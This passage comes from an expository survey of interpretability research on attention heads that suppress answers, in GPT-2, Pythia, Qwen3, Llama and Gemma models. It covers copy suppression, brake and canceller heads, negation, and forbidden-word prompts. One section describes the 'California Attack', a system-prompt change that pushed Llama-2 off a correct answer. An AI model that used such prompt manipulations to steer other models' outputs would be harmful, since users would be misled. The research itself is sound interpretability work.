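McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces a head that undoes other heads' predictions. The head might correct overconfidence. Most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, and removing 10.7's direct effect was enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident on balance. The head might also have formed in response to naive copying that the model learned earlier. The researchers suggested testing this second idea by using training checkpoints to check whether negative heads form as copying emerges.

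Dahiya and Blondin studied such checkpoints in October 2026, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each finished model, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over prompts built from the same sentence template, and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for "Mary" over "John". The three selected heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and lower its logit. Dahiya and Blondin then examined the same heads at the early checkpoint where each model does worst on the task, which is step 2000 for the two smaller models and step 1000 for the largest.

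| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected head | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Attention to the second "John", early | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Attention to the second "John", end of training | 0.934 | 0.336 | 0.527 |
| Head's output along the vector for "John", early | −0.034 | −0.005 | −0.025 |
| Head's output along the vector for "John", end of training | −6.22 | −2.10 | −7.27 |
| Fall in final logit difference when the head is replaced | 2.66 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
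| Accuracy that remains | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Early logit difference | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Early logit difference with the mature head's parameters | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Early accuracy with the mature head's parameters | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.810 |

In all three models, copying develops first, and the future suppressor is almost inactive at the early checkpoint. Over the next 1,000 steps in the 160M model, as the model began to recover, the head's attention to the second "John" rose from 0.009 to 0.849. Its output along the vector for "John" went from −0.034 to −1.34 over the same interval, and most of its eventual strength came later. In two GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained separately, replacing the future suppressor at step 1500 made almost no difference, whereas replacing it at the end of training lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51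 in the other. The suppressor was a different head in each of these two models, but it developed after copying in both.

This order fits the idea that suppression forms in response to copying, but Dahiya and Blondin leave the cause open. Suppression may become useful only once the model can produce the repeated name, or the order may come from the training data. On this task, head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct name and makes the answer less certain, while their Pythia suppressors lower the score of the wrong name and improve the answer. The Pythia heads attend to the second "John", but that alone doesn't show that a prediction of "John" triggers them, as copy suppression would require.

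When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature head's query, key, value and output parameters into the early checkpoint, the preference switched from "John" to "Mary" in all three models. This closed 35.3%, 67.9% and 40.5% of the distance to the final logit difference, in order of model size. The early model ran on its own activations, so it must already have carried much of the information that the mature head reads, and part of what it lacked was a head that could use it. The rest of the distance depends on what other components learn later.

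Replacing the head in the finished 160M model lowers the logit difference by 2.66, about 70% of its final value of 3.79. The transplant figures imply final differences of about 3.1 for the 410M model and 3.2 for the 1B model, so the losses there are about 57% and 49%. One head out of 144, 384 or 128 therefore supports about half or more of the average preference. Without it, the models still choose "Mary" in 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts. Accuracy measures only which name scores higher, so a large margin can shrink by half with few changes of answer, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy in the 1B model would conclude that this head hardly matters.

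### Heads that steer other heads

A single head can also suppress a name without directly lowering its logit. The four S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small do this by turning the name movers' attention away from "John". Wang and colleagues found that these heads put 51% of their attention on the second "John" on average. There they mostly read a pointer to where "John" first occurred, which earlier heads wrote at that position. Altering the position signal in those earlier heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced it by less than 8% as much as altering the S-Inhibition Heads.

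Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how such a signal gets from one head to another through a stream of 768 dimensions. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts. For a head in GPT-2 small, it turns the combined value and output matrix W into 64 components:

x W = Σ sᵢ (x · aᵢ) bᵢ

Each component measures how far the input x points along one direction aᵢ, scales the result by a fixed number sᵢ and writes it along another direction bᵢ. Its output always lies on a single line in the stream. Merullo and colleagues then calculated how strongly each component feeds into the attention of a later head. If A is the component's matrix and B is the matrix that governs the later head's attention, the composition score is

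score = ‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when A writes along directions that B reads. For whole heads, the scores were too noisy to pick out the known connections. For separate components, one or two in each S-Inhibition Head stood out. The strongest in head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to name mover 9.9. A one-dimensional channel of this kind is the simplest case of a low-rank subspace, meaning a small set of directions that one head writes and another reads.

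Removing one such component from the weights reduced the name mover's preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the effect was slight. Merullo and colleagues got a much larger effect by overwriting a head's whole output with a multiple of the component's output direction. Changing the multiple for a single head was enough to switch the name mover's attention from one name to the other. Changing it in one direction suppressed whichever name came first in the sentence, and changing it in the other suppressed the second. The output direction came from the weights, so it held no information about the names in the prompt. The overwriting experiment shows what the channel can control, while the 7 to 14% is closer to what one component contributes in normal use.

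Interventions on a subspace can be misleading because they may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore exchanged the values in these channels between pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. This removed 97.5% of the average logit difference and switched the model's answer to the other sentence's in 35% of cases. A baseline from earlier work gave −8% and 0%, and a vector that other researchers had optimised for the task gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The channels carry most of the signal for choosing between the two names, but exchanging their values usually doesn't reverse the answer.

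Merullo and colleagues found that the same heads are active outside the name task, mainly in lists and other places in ordinary web text where a repetition would be wrong. In their test, GPT-2 small reads a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and has to supply the missing one. Scaling a single component could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Scaling three components together could direct it to individual positions in the middle, but the regions of settings for different positions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, choosing the setting that matched the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. This shows what the channel controls, but it isn't a practical repair because the answer's position has to be known in advance. The results also indicate that selective suppression among many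 items takes several heads.

Other studies found some of these connections by different methods. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares the subspaces that heads write to and read from, and gives a high score to the link from head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the model's parameters into smaller components and traces name suppression from head 8.6 into the attention of 9.6. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) identified a two-dimensional subspace whose deletion abolished induction in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction is the copying of whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The result makes low-rank channels plausible in larger models, but this channel supports a behaviour rather than suppressing one.

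S-Inhibition Heads are easy to miss despite their importance. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) compares automatic searches for the part of GPT-2 small that performs the name task. Edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates each connection's importance separately, gave these heads low scores and dropped some of them when it had to discard 94% of the model. It took four seconds and found a circuit with a logit difference of 3.13. A hybrid method that used those scores only to make a generous first selection kept all four heads and reached 3.42, but took 1,579 seconds.

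### How far the case generalises

Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppressors in Pythia models with more than six billion parameters. When they repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 medium, two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most opposed the correct name. They also noticed a link with anti-induction heads, which earlier researchers had found using repeated sequences of random tokens. After "A B … A", an anti-induction head attends to B and lowers its logit. Across several families of models, heads that lowered the correct name's logit in the Mary-and-John task also tended to lower B's logit in repeated sequences, and head 10.7 ranked first in GPT-2 small on both measures.

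McDougall and colleagues found no head in larger models that showed copy suppression as clearly as 10.7 when they projected its output onto the stored token vectors. In Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, the clearest copy suppressors they found were head 26.28 in the 7-billion-parameter version and head 30.24 in the 13-billion one, but both made much smaller direct contributions. Some Llama-2 heads suppressed copies in ordinary text without showing anti-induction, so the two behaviours overlapped only partly. On the name task, the direct contributions were smaller still, and the heads did not divide into those that promote the correct name and those that oppose it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more attention heads spread the behaviour over more of them. They inferred this from the sizes of direct contributions, which would also shrink if the larger models suppressed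 copies less or did so through other components.

The Pythia results only partly support this explanation. The share of the logit difference that depends on the selected head falls from about 70% to 57% to 49% as the models grow. But the 1B model has the fewest heads of the three, 128 compared with 384 in the 410M model, so the number of heads can't be the whole reason.

A head can also lower the scores of copied tokens without following the three steps. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which one head copies numbers from a list while another attends to the same numbers and lowers their scores, slightly adjusting what the copying head writes. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't be reacting to the copying head's output. Negative copying weights alone therefore don't show that an earlier prediction triggers a head.

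Single heads also have measurable but modest effects in a more recent model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests Gemma 3-12B on 1,540 pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. The negation should make the model switch from its original answer to another. Replacing what head 31.13 read from the answer tokens in the negated prompt with what it read in the version without negation made the original answer about 14% more probable (a log-probability increase of 0.129 nats). Replacing the full outputs of five selected heads with those from the version without negation shifted the normalised gap between the two answers by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of five heads from the same layers. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B, five heads chosen in the same way shifted the gap by 29.5%, but random heads shifted it by 12.0%.

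## When do many attention heads suppress together?

Gao and Gao found a group of twenty-four attention heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B that together suppress correct labels in the labelling task described earlier. Removing all of them makes the model much more likely to label a sentence correctly, although removing any one changes little.

### Twenty-four brakes in one task

A typical example in the prompt is "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar". If complaints are labelled "bar" and compliments "foo", the model can learn what the labels mean only from the prompt. With six examples of each label, Qwen3-4B gives the correct label a higher log-probability than the wrong one by an average of 0.68 nats, or odds of about two to one.

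Gao and Gao looked for brakes by replacing the output of each head in layers 21 to 35, one at a time, with its average. They did this at the last position only, on 144 prompts, and ranked the heads by how much the margin changed. Then they ablated the top twenty-four brakes together on new prompts. These heads lie in layers 22 to 34. Ablating them produced the 1.39-nat rise mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), which nearly tripled the margin. Ablating random heads produced a rise of 0.22 nats.

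Removing only head 31.30, the strongest brake, raised the margin by 0.13 nats, about 9% of the joint effect. If the effects add, it takes at least six heads to reach half of the joint effect. Gao and Gao compare the 0.13 with a margin of 1.3 nats, but 1.33 is the change in the margin when the new sentence changes class. The average margin is 0.68 nats, and 0.13 is about a fifth of that.

The group of suppressing heads has no clear boundary. When Gao and Gao removed the heads in layers 28 to 35 to which they had assigned no role, the margin rose by another 0.09 to 0.17 nats, depending on the kind of label. The lower layers contain almost no brakes. Of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19, there were only two whose removal helped the answer, and neither removal raised the margin by more than 0.02 nats. These tests altered the heads' outputs only at the last position, so they could have missed a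 head that suppresses labels earlier in the prompt.

### What the brakes hold back

According to Gao and Gao, the brakes write against the most recent label in the prompt. Shuffling the examples does not change the average margin, but it shifts the margin by over one nat in half of the prompts, which is enough to change many answers. The shift comes from the readers, the heads that find matching examples and copy their labels. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first if nothing else differs.

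The brakes counteract the model's preference for the last label. The two roughly cancel with twelve examples, but with six the brakes are stronger and the model is biased against the last label. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the average margin improved, but the model favoured whichever label came last, so its answer depended more on the order of the examples.

The brakes must do more than oppose the last label. If the last label is correct in half of the prompts, a head that opposed only that label would hurt the answer as often as it helped, and removing it would barely change the average margin. Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, so they probably also oppose the correct label more generally. This fits Gao and Gao's description of them as heads that push down a label other heads are copying, much like copy-suppression heads. But ablation doesn't show whether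 an earlier prediction triggers the brakes, as copy suppression requires.

It is also unclear what in training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao expected them to grow stronger if they fine-tuned the model on prompts with many examples, where a preference for recent labels lowers accuracy. But after 400 steps of this training, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 after the same amount of training on prompts with few examples. The readers changed instead. In both fine-tuned models, removing them lowered the margin about three times as much as before.

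### Llama and SmolLM3

Llama-3.2-3B has a similar group of brakes, but removing heads one at a time barely reveals it. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 separately. No removal changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. Removing the twenty-four top-ranked brakes together on new prompts raised the margin by 1.90 nats (interval 1.12 to 2.67), compared with 0.12 for random heads. With six examples instead of twelve, the rise was 0.57, compared with 0.16 for random heads.

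The strongest brake in Llama accounts for only about 6% of the joint effect of 1.90 nats. The individual effects of the twenty-four brakes probably add up to less than the joint effect, because at most 17 heads had an effect above 0.03 and some of those were readers. If so, the other brakes partly compensate for the loss of any one, and testing heads one at a time understates what each contributes.

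The sixteen Llama heads described earlier that keep the readers' attention on the sink are a separate group. Gao and Gao had selected them for their high induction scores. Heads of this type normally promote copying, but here they suppress it.

The results for SmolLM3-3B are more mixed. Gao and Gao trace most of the effect that the order of the examples has on the answer to three individual heads, but many more heads suppress the answer as a whole. Removing every head in layers 18 to 29 that had no assigned role raised the margin by 2.20 nats when the labels were rare words and by 1.45 nats when they were symbols such as "foo".

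### The argument from limited output

Gao and Gao argue that a model needs many heads for this task because each head can add only a little to a logit. This is the gain bound introduced earlier, by which a margin of M nats needs at least M/β heads if none can contribute more than β. The limit for a single head follows from how it reads and writes. Suppose a head puts a share m of its attention on the example labels, and let Δ be the difference between what it reads at the two labels. Its value and output matrices, combined as W, turn this difference into ΔW. The head's direct contribution is the dot product of m·ΔW with w, divided by ρ, where w and ρ are the same as in direct logit attribution. Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths,

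size of a head's direct contribution ≤ m ‖ΔW‖ ‖w‖ / ρ

If the brakes in Qwen3-4B suppress the answer by 1.39 nats through direct contributions, and each contributes at most 0.2 nats, at least seven brakes must be involved.

The inequality is sound, but the 0.2 is only the largest contribution Gao and Gao measured in Qwen3-4B, and the derivation doesn't explain why contributions aren't larger. Heads in other transformers have much larger effects. Replacing the suppressor Dahiya and Blondin studied in the smallest Pythia model had an effect of 2.66 nats. In the small transformer Gao and Gao trained from scratch, one or two heads in the last layer read out the answer, and the margin was close to 10 nats. The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't force a model to spread suppression over many heads.

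The bound also applies only to what heads write directly into the logits. A single head could suppress an answer by much more than 0.2 nats by changing what many later heads read. The evidence against such a head in Qwen3-4B is that removing heads one at a time never had a large effect.

Gao and Gao tested whether the task is spread over many heads only because each head's output is weak. If so, amplifying a few heads should make up for removing the others. Removing seventeen of twenty selected reader heads lowered the margin by 0.89 nats with rare-word labels and by 0.50 nats with symbols. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced these drops only to 0.46 and 0.44 nats, and multiplying by eight made them larger again. The seventeen heads apparently carry information that the other three lack.

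A second test gave weak support at best. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, and the interval included zero. Both tests used heads that promote the answer, so it remains unknown whether a few amplified brakes could replace the rest.

The bound gives a minimum number of heads once their individual strength is known. Training determines that strength, which heads take part, and how many there are beyond the minimum. Gao and Gao expect any model that does this task to need a group of readers, provided no single head can write the whole answer, but they treat brakes as a feature that training may or may not produce.

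### From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

Gao and Gao also compared four sizes of Qwen3, removing each head in the upper layers separately. For this comparison they added labels that are ordinary words. In the natural version, sentences about animals carry the label "animal" and sentences about food carry "food". In the exchanged version, the two labels swap places, so the examples point to one answer and the meaning of the words points to the other. The two margins separate these influences:

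R = (natural margin + exchanged margin) / 2

P = (natural margin − exchanged margin) / 2

R is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words. The exchanged margin equals R − P, so it is positive when the examples have more influence than the meaning.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
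| Heads whose removal raises the margin | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Sum of their effects (nats) | 0.82 | 1.21 | 3.76 | 3.27 |
| Heads whose removal raises P | 23 | 24 | 54 | 74 |
| Sum of their effects on P (nats) | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.61 | 4.03 |
| R (nats) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P (nats) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
| Exchanged margin (nats) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The number and combined effect of brakes on the answer peak at 4B parameters, rather than growing steadily with model size as Gao and Gao had predicted. The counts are rough because some heads will qualify as brakes by chance. A head counts as a brake if the 95% interval for its effect lies above zero, and about seven of 288 heads, or 16 of 640, would pass that test even if none had any effect.

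Brakes on word meaning grow with each increase in model size, as does the exchanged margin. Gao and Gao think this partly explains why larger models follow exchanged labels better. But P, the influence these brakes oppose, grows too. The brakes' combined effect is 1.6, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.4 times P at the four sizes, so the larger models don't suppress word meaning more strongly relative to P. The exchanged margin rises because R grows faster than P, and the readers' combined effect also increases at every step, from 2.08 to 5.94 nats.

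Suppression is more concentrated in the smaller models. Head 22.7 is the strongest brake in both the 0.6B and the 1.7B model. Its effects, 0.27 and 0.43 nats respectively, are each about a third of the model's total. The five strongest brakes in the 4B model are at the same positions as those in the 8B model. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the shared positions come from how the models were initialised, the order of the training data or the task itself.

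Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the brakes and what they oppose by similar proportions. P is 2.52 nats in the original Qwen3-4B and 6.75 in the instruction-tuned version. Removing the heads in layers 16 to 27 that have no assigned role raises P by about 2 nats in the original and 4.9 in the tuned version, which is between 70 and 80% of P in both.

### Writers and cancellers

Brakes also occur among heads that carry information about the task shown in the prompt. Earlier researchers found that adding up the outputs of certain heads gives a function vector, which makes a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without any examples. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that some heads of this general kind work against the correct answer.

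In Wang's main tasks, a prompt contains four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labelled A or B, and a fifth pair for the model to label. The labels follow a hidden rule. In the "hierarchical" family, the rule is a comparison, such as whether the first number is above 3 or whether the two add up to more than 7. In the "modular" family, the rule is whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families on Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, which gives six settings.

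In each setting, Wang shortlisted the heads whose direct contribution depended on the example labels and those with the largest direct contributions in either direction. Wang then compared prompts that ended in the same pair but followed different rules, and measured how much of the difference in margin each head's direct contribution could restore. A head that restored at least 5% is a "writer", and one that moved the margin at least 5% the wrong way is a "canceller". There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each setting in which it qualified.

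Wang fixed these groups and set their outputs to zero on 500 new prompts per setting:

| Setting | Cancellers | Margin change without cancellers | Margin change without writers | Margin change without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 6 | +0.29 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 4 | +0.16 | −0.56 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
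| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 4 | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 3 | +0.16 | −0.39 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | 6 | +0.21 | −0.99 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 4 | +0.13 | −0.49 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised both the margin and the accuracy in all six settings. In the first row, removing the writers or the cancellers alone changed the margin by about a quarter of a nat or more, but removing both together left it unchanged on average. A researcher who ablated only the whole set might have missed the brakes and concluded that the set played no part in the task.

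The accuracy gains are weaker evidence than the margins. The intact models do only slightly better than guessing, and replacing the cancellers with their average outputs instead of zeros changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points. One label may also be correct more often than the other. If Wang drew the rules and number pairs evenly, always giving the more common label would be right about 61% of the time in the hierarchical family and 71% in the modular one. Removing heads could then improve accuracy just by pushing the model towards that label. Replacing the writers with their averages raised accuracy in all three modular settings, even though it lowered the margin. But removing the cancellers raised the margin in every setting, with both kinds of ablation. The main comparison is between cancellers and writers, so it doesn't show what removing random heads would do.

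These brakes are more concentrated than those in Qwen3-4B. In Wang's estimates for individual heads, the strongest canceller accounts for 30 to 60% of the group's total negative effect, and one to three heads account for half. The 5% threshold exaggerates the concentration somewhat because it leaves out weaker cancellers.

In the 410M model, head 11.4 is the strongest canceller in both families. Almost all of its negative contribution comes from the positions of the example labels. Wang kept the head's attention fixed but shuffled the values it read from different positions, which removed 82% of that contribution in the hierarchical family and 52% in the modular one. The head therefore suppresses the answer using what it reads from the examples. Most cancellers have a writer in an earlier layer, so they might be reacting to what the writers produce, but the layer order alone doesn't prove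 this.

### Heads that change role

A canceller on one task can support the correct answer on another. In all three Pythia models, the groups of heads that Wang found with one family of rules kept their roles on the other. When the 410M model had to name capital cities, removing either group of cancellers still raised the correct answer's logit, by 0.14 and 0.23 nats. But when it had to give antonyms, removing the cancellers found with the hierarchical family lowered that logit by 1.56 nats, so together these heads were supporting the correct answer.

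The three cancellers from the modular family all belong to the hierarchical group of six, but removing only those three had almost no effect on antonyms (+0.03 nats). The support for antonyms must come from the other three heads, 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15, or from how they interact with the rest. Head 11.4 also changed sign, but its effect was small. Removing it lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.069 nats and had little effect on capitals. So a group can reverse its role on a new task even if some of its members have little effect there.

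### Suppressing heads that do not read the word

In the cases so far, brakes oppose an answer that the examples in the prompt support. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found heads that oppose a word the model isn't supposed to write. They used a system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) to tell Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B that the models loved a particular animal, then asked the models to continue a list of numbers. The instruction raised the logit of the animal's name even while the models were writing numbers.

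Four heads in each model worked against this rise in the name's logit, in lists of numbers as well as in five other formats. In Qwen3-4B they are in the last two layers, and in Llama they are in layers 24 to 27 of 28. Kim and Choi replaced the outputs of these heads with those the model produced on the same text under a neutral instruction. The rise then grew to between 111 and 127% of its original size in Qwen3-4B and to between 103 and 110% in Llama. When they replaced random heads instead, it stayed between 94 and 106%. The effect is clear in Qwen3-4B, but the range for Llama overlaps with that of the random heads. Because the four heads were replaced together, these figures don't show how much each one contributes to the suppression.

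Unlike copy-suppression heads, the four heads that Kim and Choi found get at most 2% of their effect from the word they suppress, which is the animal's name in the prompt. They instead read information about the animal that middle-layer heads have already copied to the tokens of the user's question. Other late heads read the same information and raise the name's logit, while these four lower it. A search for heads that attend to a word and lower its logit would therefore miss them.

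## What happens inside a model told not to say something?

Kim and Choi found heads that suppress a word the prompt makes more likely but doesn't forbid. When a prompt forbids a word, or asks a question with "not" in it, some heads lower the unwanted answer's score, others stop retrieving it, and other components promote a replacement. The forbidden concept often remains detectable inside the model.

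### Thirty-five components in Llama-2

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied prohibitions in the chat versions of Llama-2. Their system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully in a single word but never to use one forbidden word. The user supplies the beginning of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "California", the model can't obey both instructions. Forbidding "Florida" creates no conflict, so it serves as the comparison. Forbidding the correct answer instead of a wrong one reduced the odds of the correct answer more than 1,000-fold on average, a drop of about 7 nats in log-odds.

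To find out which components write this suppression, Wang and colleagues split the final vector into its terms. The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,057 of them: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They took the sum from the "Florida" prompt and exchanged one term for its counterpart from the "California" prompt:

effect of component i = L(r₁ + … + rᵢ′ + … + rₙ) − L(r₁ + … + rᵢ + … + rₙ)

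The r terms come from the "Florida" prompt and the rᵢ′ terms come from the "California" prompt. L is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), so a negative effect means the component suppresses the answer.

They then ranked the components from most to least suppressive and exchanged the top one, then the top two, and so on. The first 35 (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) suppressed the answer as strongly on average as all 1,057 together. It took 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion one, even though larger models have more components.

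The 35 components are only about 3% of those in the 7B model, but suppression is still spread across a group. If they share about 7 nats, each contributes roughly 0.2 nats on average. The true number of suppressors is probably higher, because the 35 match only the net effect. When Wang and colleagues exchanged the last components in the ranking, the total suppression fell sharply. Those components therefore push the forbidden answer back up, and must offset further suppressors in the middle of the ranking. Like direct logit attribution, the method also misses heads that act earlier, such as those that carry the prohibition to the suppressors.

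### What the suppressor heads respond to

Most of the strongest suppressor heads attend to the forbidden word and lower its score. The top ten put 19.64% of their attention on that word on average, compared with 0.86% for the remaining heads. Wang and colleagues also calculated how each head would change token scores if it read a single token from the vocabulary. Their suppression score is the head's effect on that token's score minus its effect on the scores of other tokens, so a negative value means the head lowers the token it reads relative to other tokens. The top ten averaged −1.22, and the other heads averaged +0.12.

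Individual heads vary widely around these averages. Head 18.9, the strongest suppressor, gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention and had a suppression score of −2.5. Head 31.27, twelfth in the ranking, gave the word only 0.04% of its attention and scored −0.4. Head 19.13 attended to the word more than 31.27 did and has more suppressive weights, but it is not among the 35. So attention and weights together don't reliably identify which heads suppress the answer.

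Like the copy suppressor in GPT-2 small, these heads are affected by what the model is about to produce. They attend more to the forbidden word when it is also the correct answer. But in copy suppression the query matches the predicted word, whereas the query of head 18.9 does not seem to be specific to one word. Wang and colleagues took the query that this head computes when the prompt forbids the correct answer, and applied it to a prompt that forbids a different word. The attention it gave to that word correlated strongly with its attention to the correct answer in the original prompt. Despite considerable effort, the team could not fully explain the attention of even one suppressor head.

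### Does the behaviour have a simple explanation?

Some suppressor heads respond to words that the prompt doesn't forbid. Head 27.29, for example, tends to attend to "California" even when the forbidden word is a different one. Wang and colleagues used this to build the California Attack. When the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the 7B model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. When they changed the system prompt to describe an assistant "from California", the probability of "California" fell to 17.7% and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

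Those two extra words lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by about 4.8 nats. When the team replaced the top suppressor head's output with the one it had produced without those words, "California" recovered to 37.3% and became the top answer again. This restored about 1 of the 4.8 nats, so the head was partly responsible, but most of the effect came from other components.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relies on messy heuristics more than on a simple algorithm. They argued that if even this behaviour resists a simple explanation, some of the main goals of interpretability may be very difficult or impossible to reach. But they allowed that stronger models may have cleaner mechanisms, or that heads and MLP layers may be the wrong units for the analysis.

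Andy Arditi, another interpretability researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the attack. He thought the team's analysis had explained part of the behaviour and correctly predicted a new failure, because they had found the attack by studying what the heads attend to. The team agreed that the analysis could predict some failures, but replied that a complete account would also have to predict when the attack fails. They doubted that anyone could write down a rule for that in a hundred pages.

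The two sides apply different standards of explanation, and the experiments support Arditi's weaker claim. One team's failure to find a short explanation doesn't establish the stronger claim that none exists. That team also didn't examine the seven MLP layers and counted only direct effects.

### Suppressing one answer or constructing another

A model can also avoid an answer by promoting other answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable answers such as "mammal".

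Researchers tested 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negating word. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could tell from the vector at the end of the negated phrase whether "not" was present, with near-perfect accuracy by layer 4, so attention had already moved that information to the phrase. The researchers then restricted attention at the last position to the first token and the current one, so that heads there could not collect information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14.

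Zhou and colleagues projected the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary to see what they contribute. They asked another language model whether the ten most promoted tokens were related to the negated concept, and whether the ten most demoted tokens were related to the original one. For "not in Asia", the promoted tokens included "America". For "not in Europe", the demoted tokens included "Europeans". At least one layer promoted a related token in more than 80% of the examples, but evidence of suppression appeared in just over 30%. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14.

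Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model uses both suppression and construction, and that construction plays the larger part. The evidence that both occur is stronger than the evidence that construction matters more. Many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a promoted token is more likely to count as related. The percentages also measure how often a recognisable token appears, not how many nats it gains or loses. Suppression that works by reducing attention to a word would leave no demoted tokens, so the percentages would miss it.

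In these experiments, six models were 92 to 97% accurate on plain prompts but only 45 to 58% accurate on negated ones. They still registered the negation, which shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the concept regardless of the "not". Switching off attention from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69%. In those cases, a wrong answer had scored higher than the right one, and adding a brake on the wrong answer would be only one way to correct the error.

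### Five heads in Gemma 3

A question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not contain the unwanted answer, "Madrid". A model could retrieve "Madrid" and then exclude it, or retrieve it less strongly to begin with. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* offers evidence that models retrieve the unwanted answer less strongly and also promote another answer of the same kind.

For the five-head test described earlier, the researchers chose heads whose attention changes greatly when a negation enters the question, and restored their outputs from the plain question. With G as the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer, the measure is

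shift = (G negated − G after the intervention) / (G negated − G plain)

A shift of 100% would remove the negation's whole effect on the gap. Replacing the five chosen heads shifted the gap more than replacing random heads did, by 19.3 percentage points in Gemma 3-12B and 17.5 in Gemma 3-4B. The chosen heads therefore have a similar specific effect in both models. The total shift is higher in the 4B model (29.5%) because replacing any heads, even random ones, shifts the gap more in that model.

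The results for Gemma 3-12B show that the heads account for only part of the change:

| Restored to its value on the plain question | Original answer (nats) | New answer (nats) | Shift in the gap | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What head 31.13 reads from words such as "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% | not given |
| Five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 MLP neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% | 0.1% |
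| Five heads and 256 neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% | 2.2% |

Restoring the heads and neurons together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects, so their effects partly overlap. Restoring both still leaves almost two thirds of the gap.

Many other heads could each contribute a little to this remainder, so it doesn't imply that a single controlling head was missed. The attention changes are spread widely across the later layers, where the top 1% of heads account for only 4.1% of the total change and the top 10% for 24.6%. The choice of five was also arbitrary, and the components that the researchers left alone still received the negated question. The intervention may also have missed some of the effect because it changed only the last position of the prompt and did not continue while the model wrote its answer.

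### Reading an answer less

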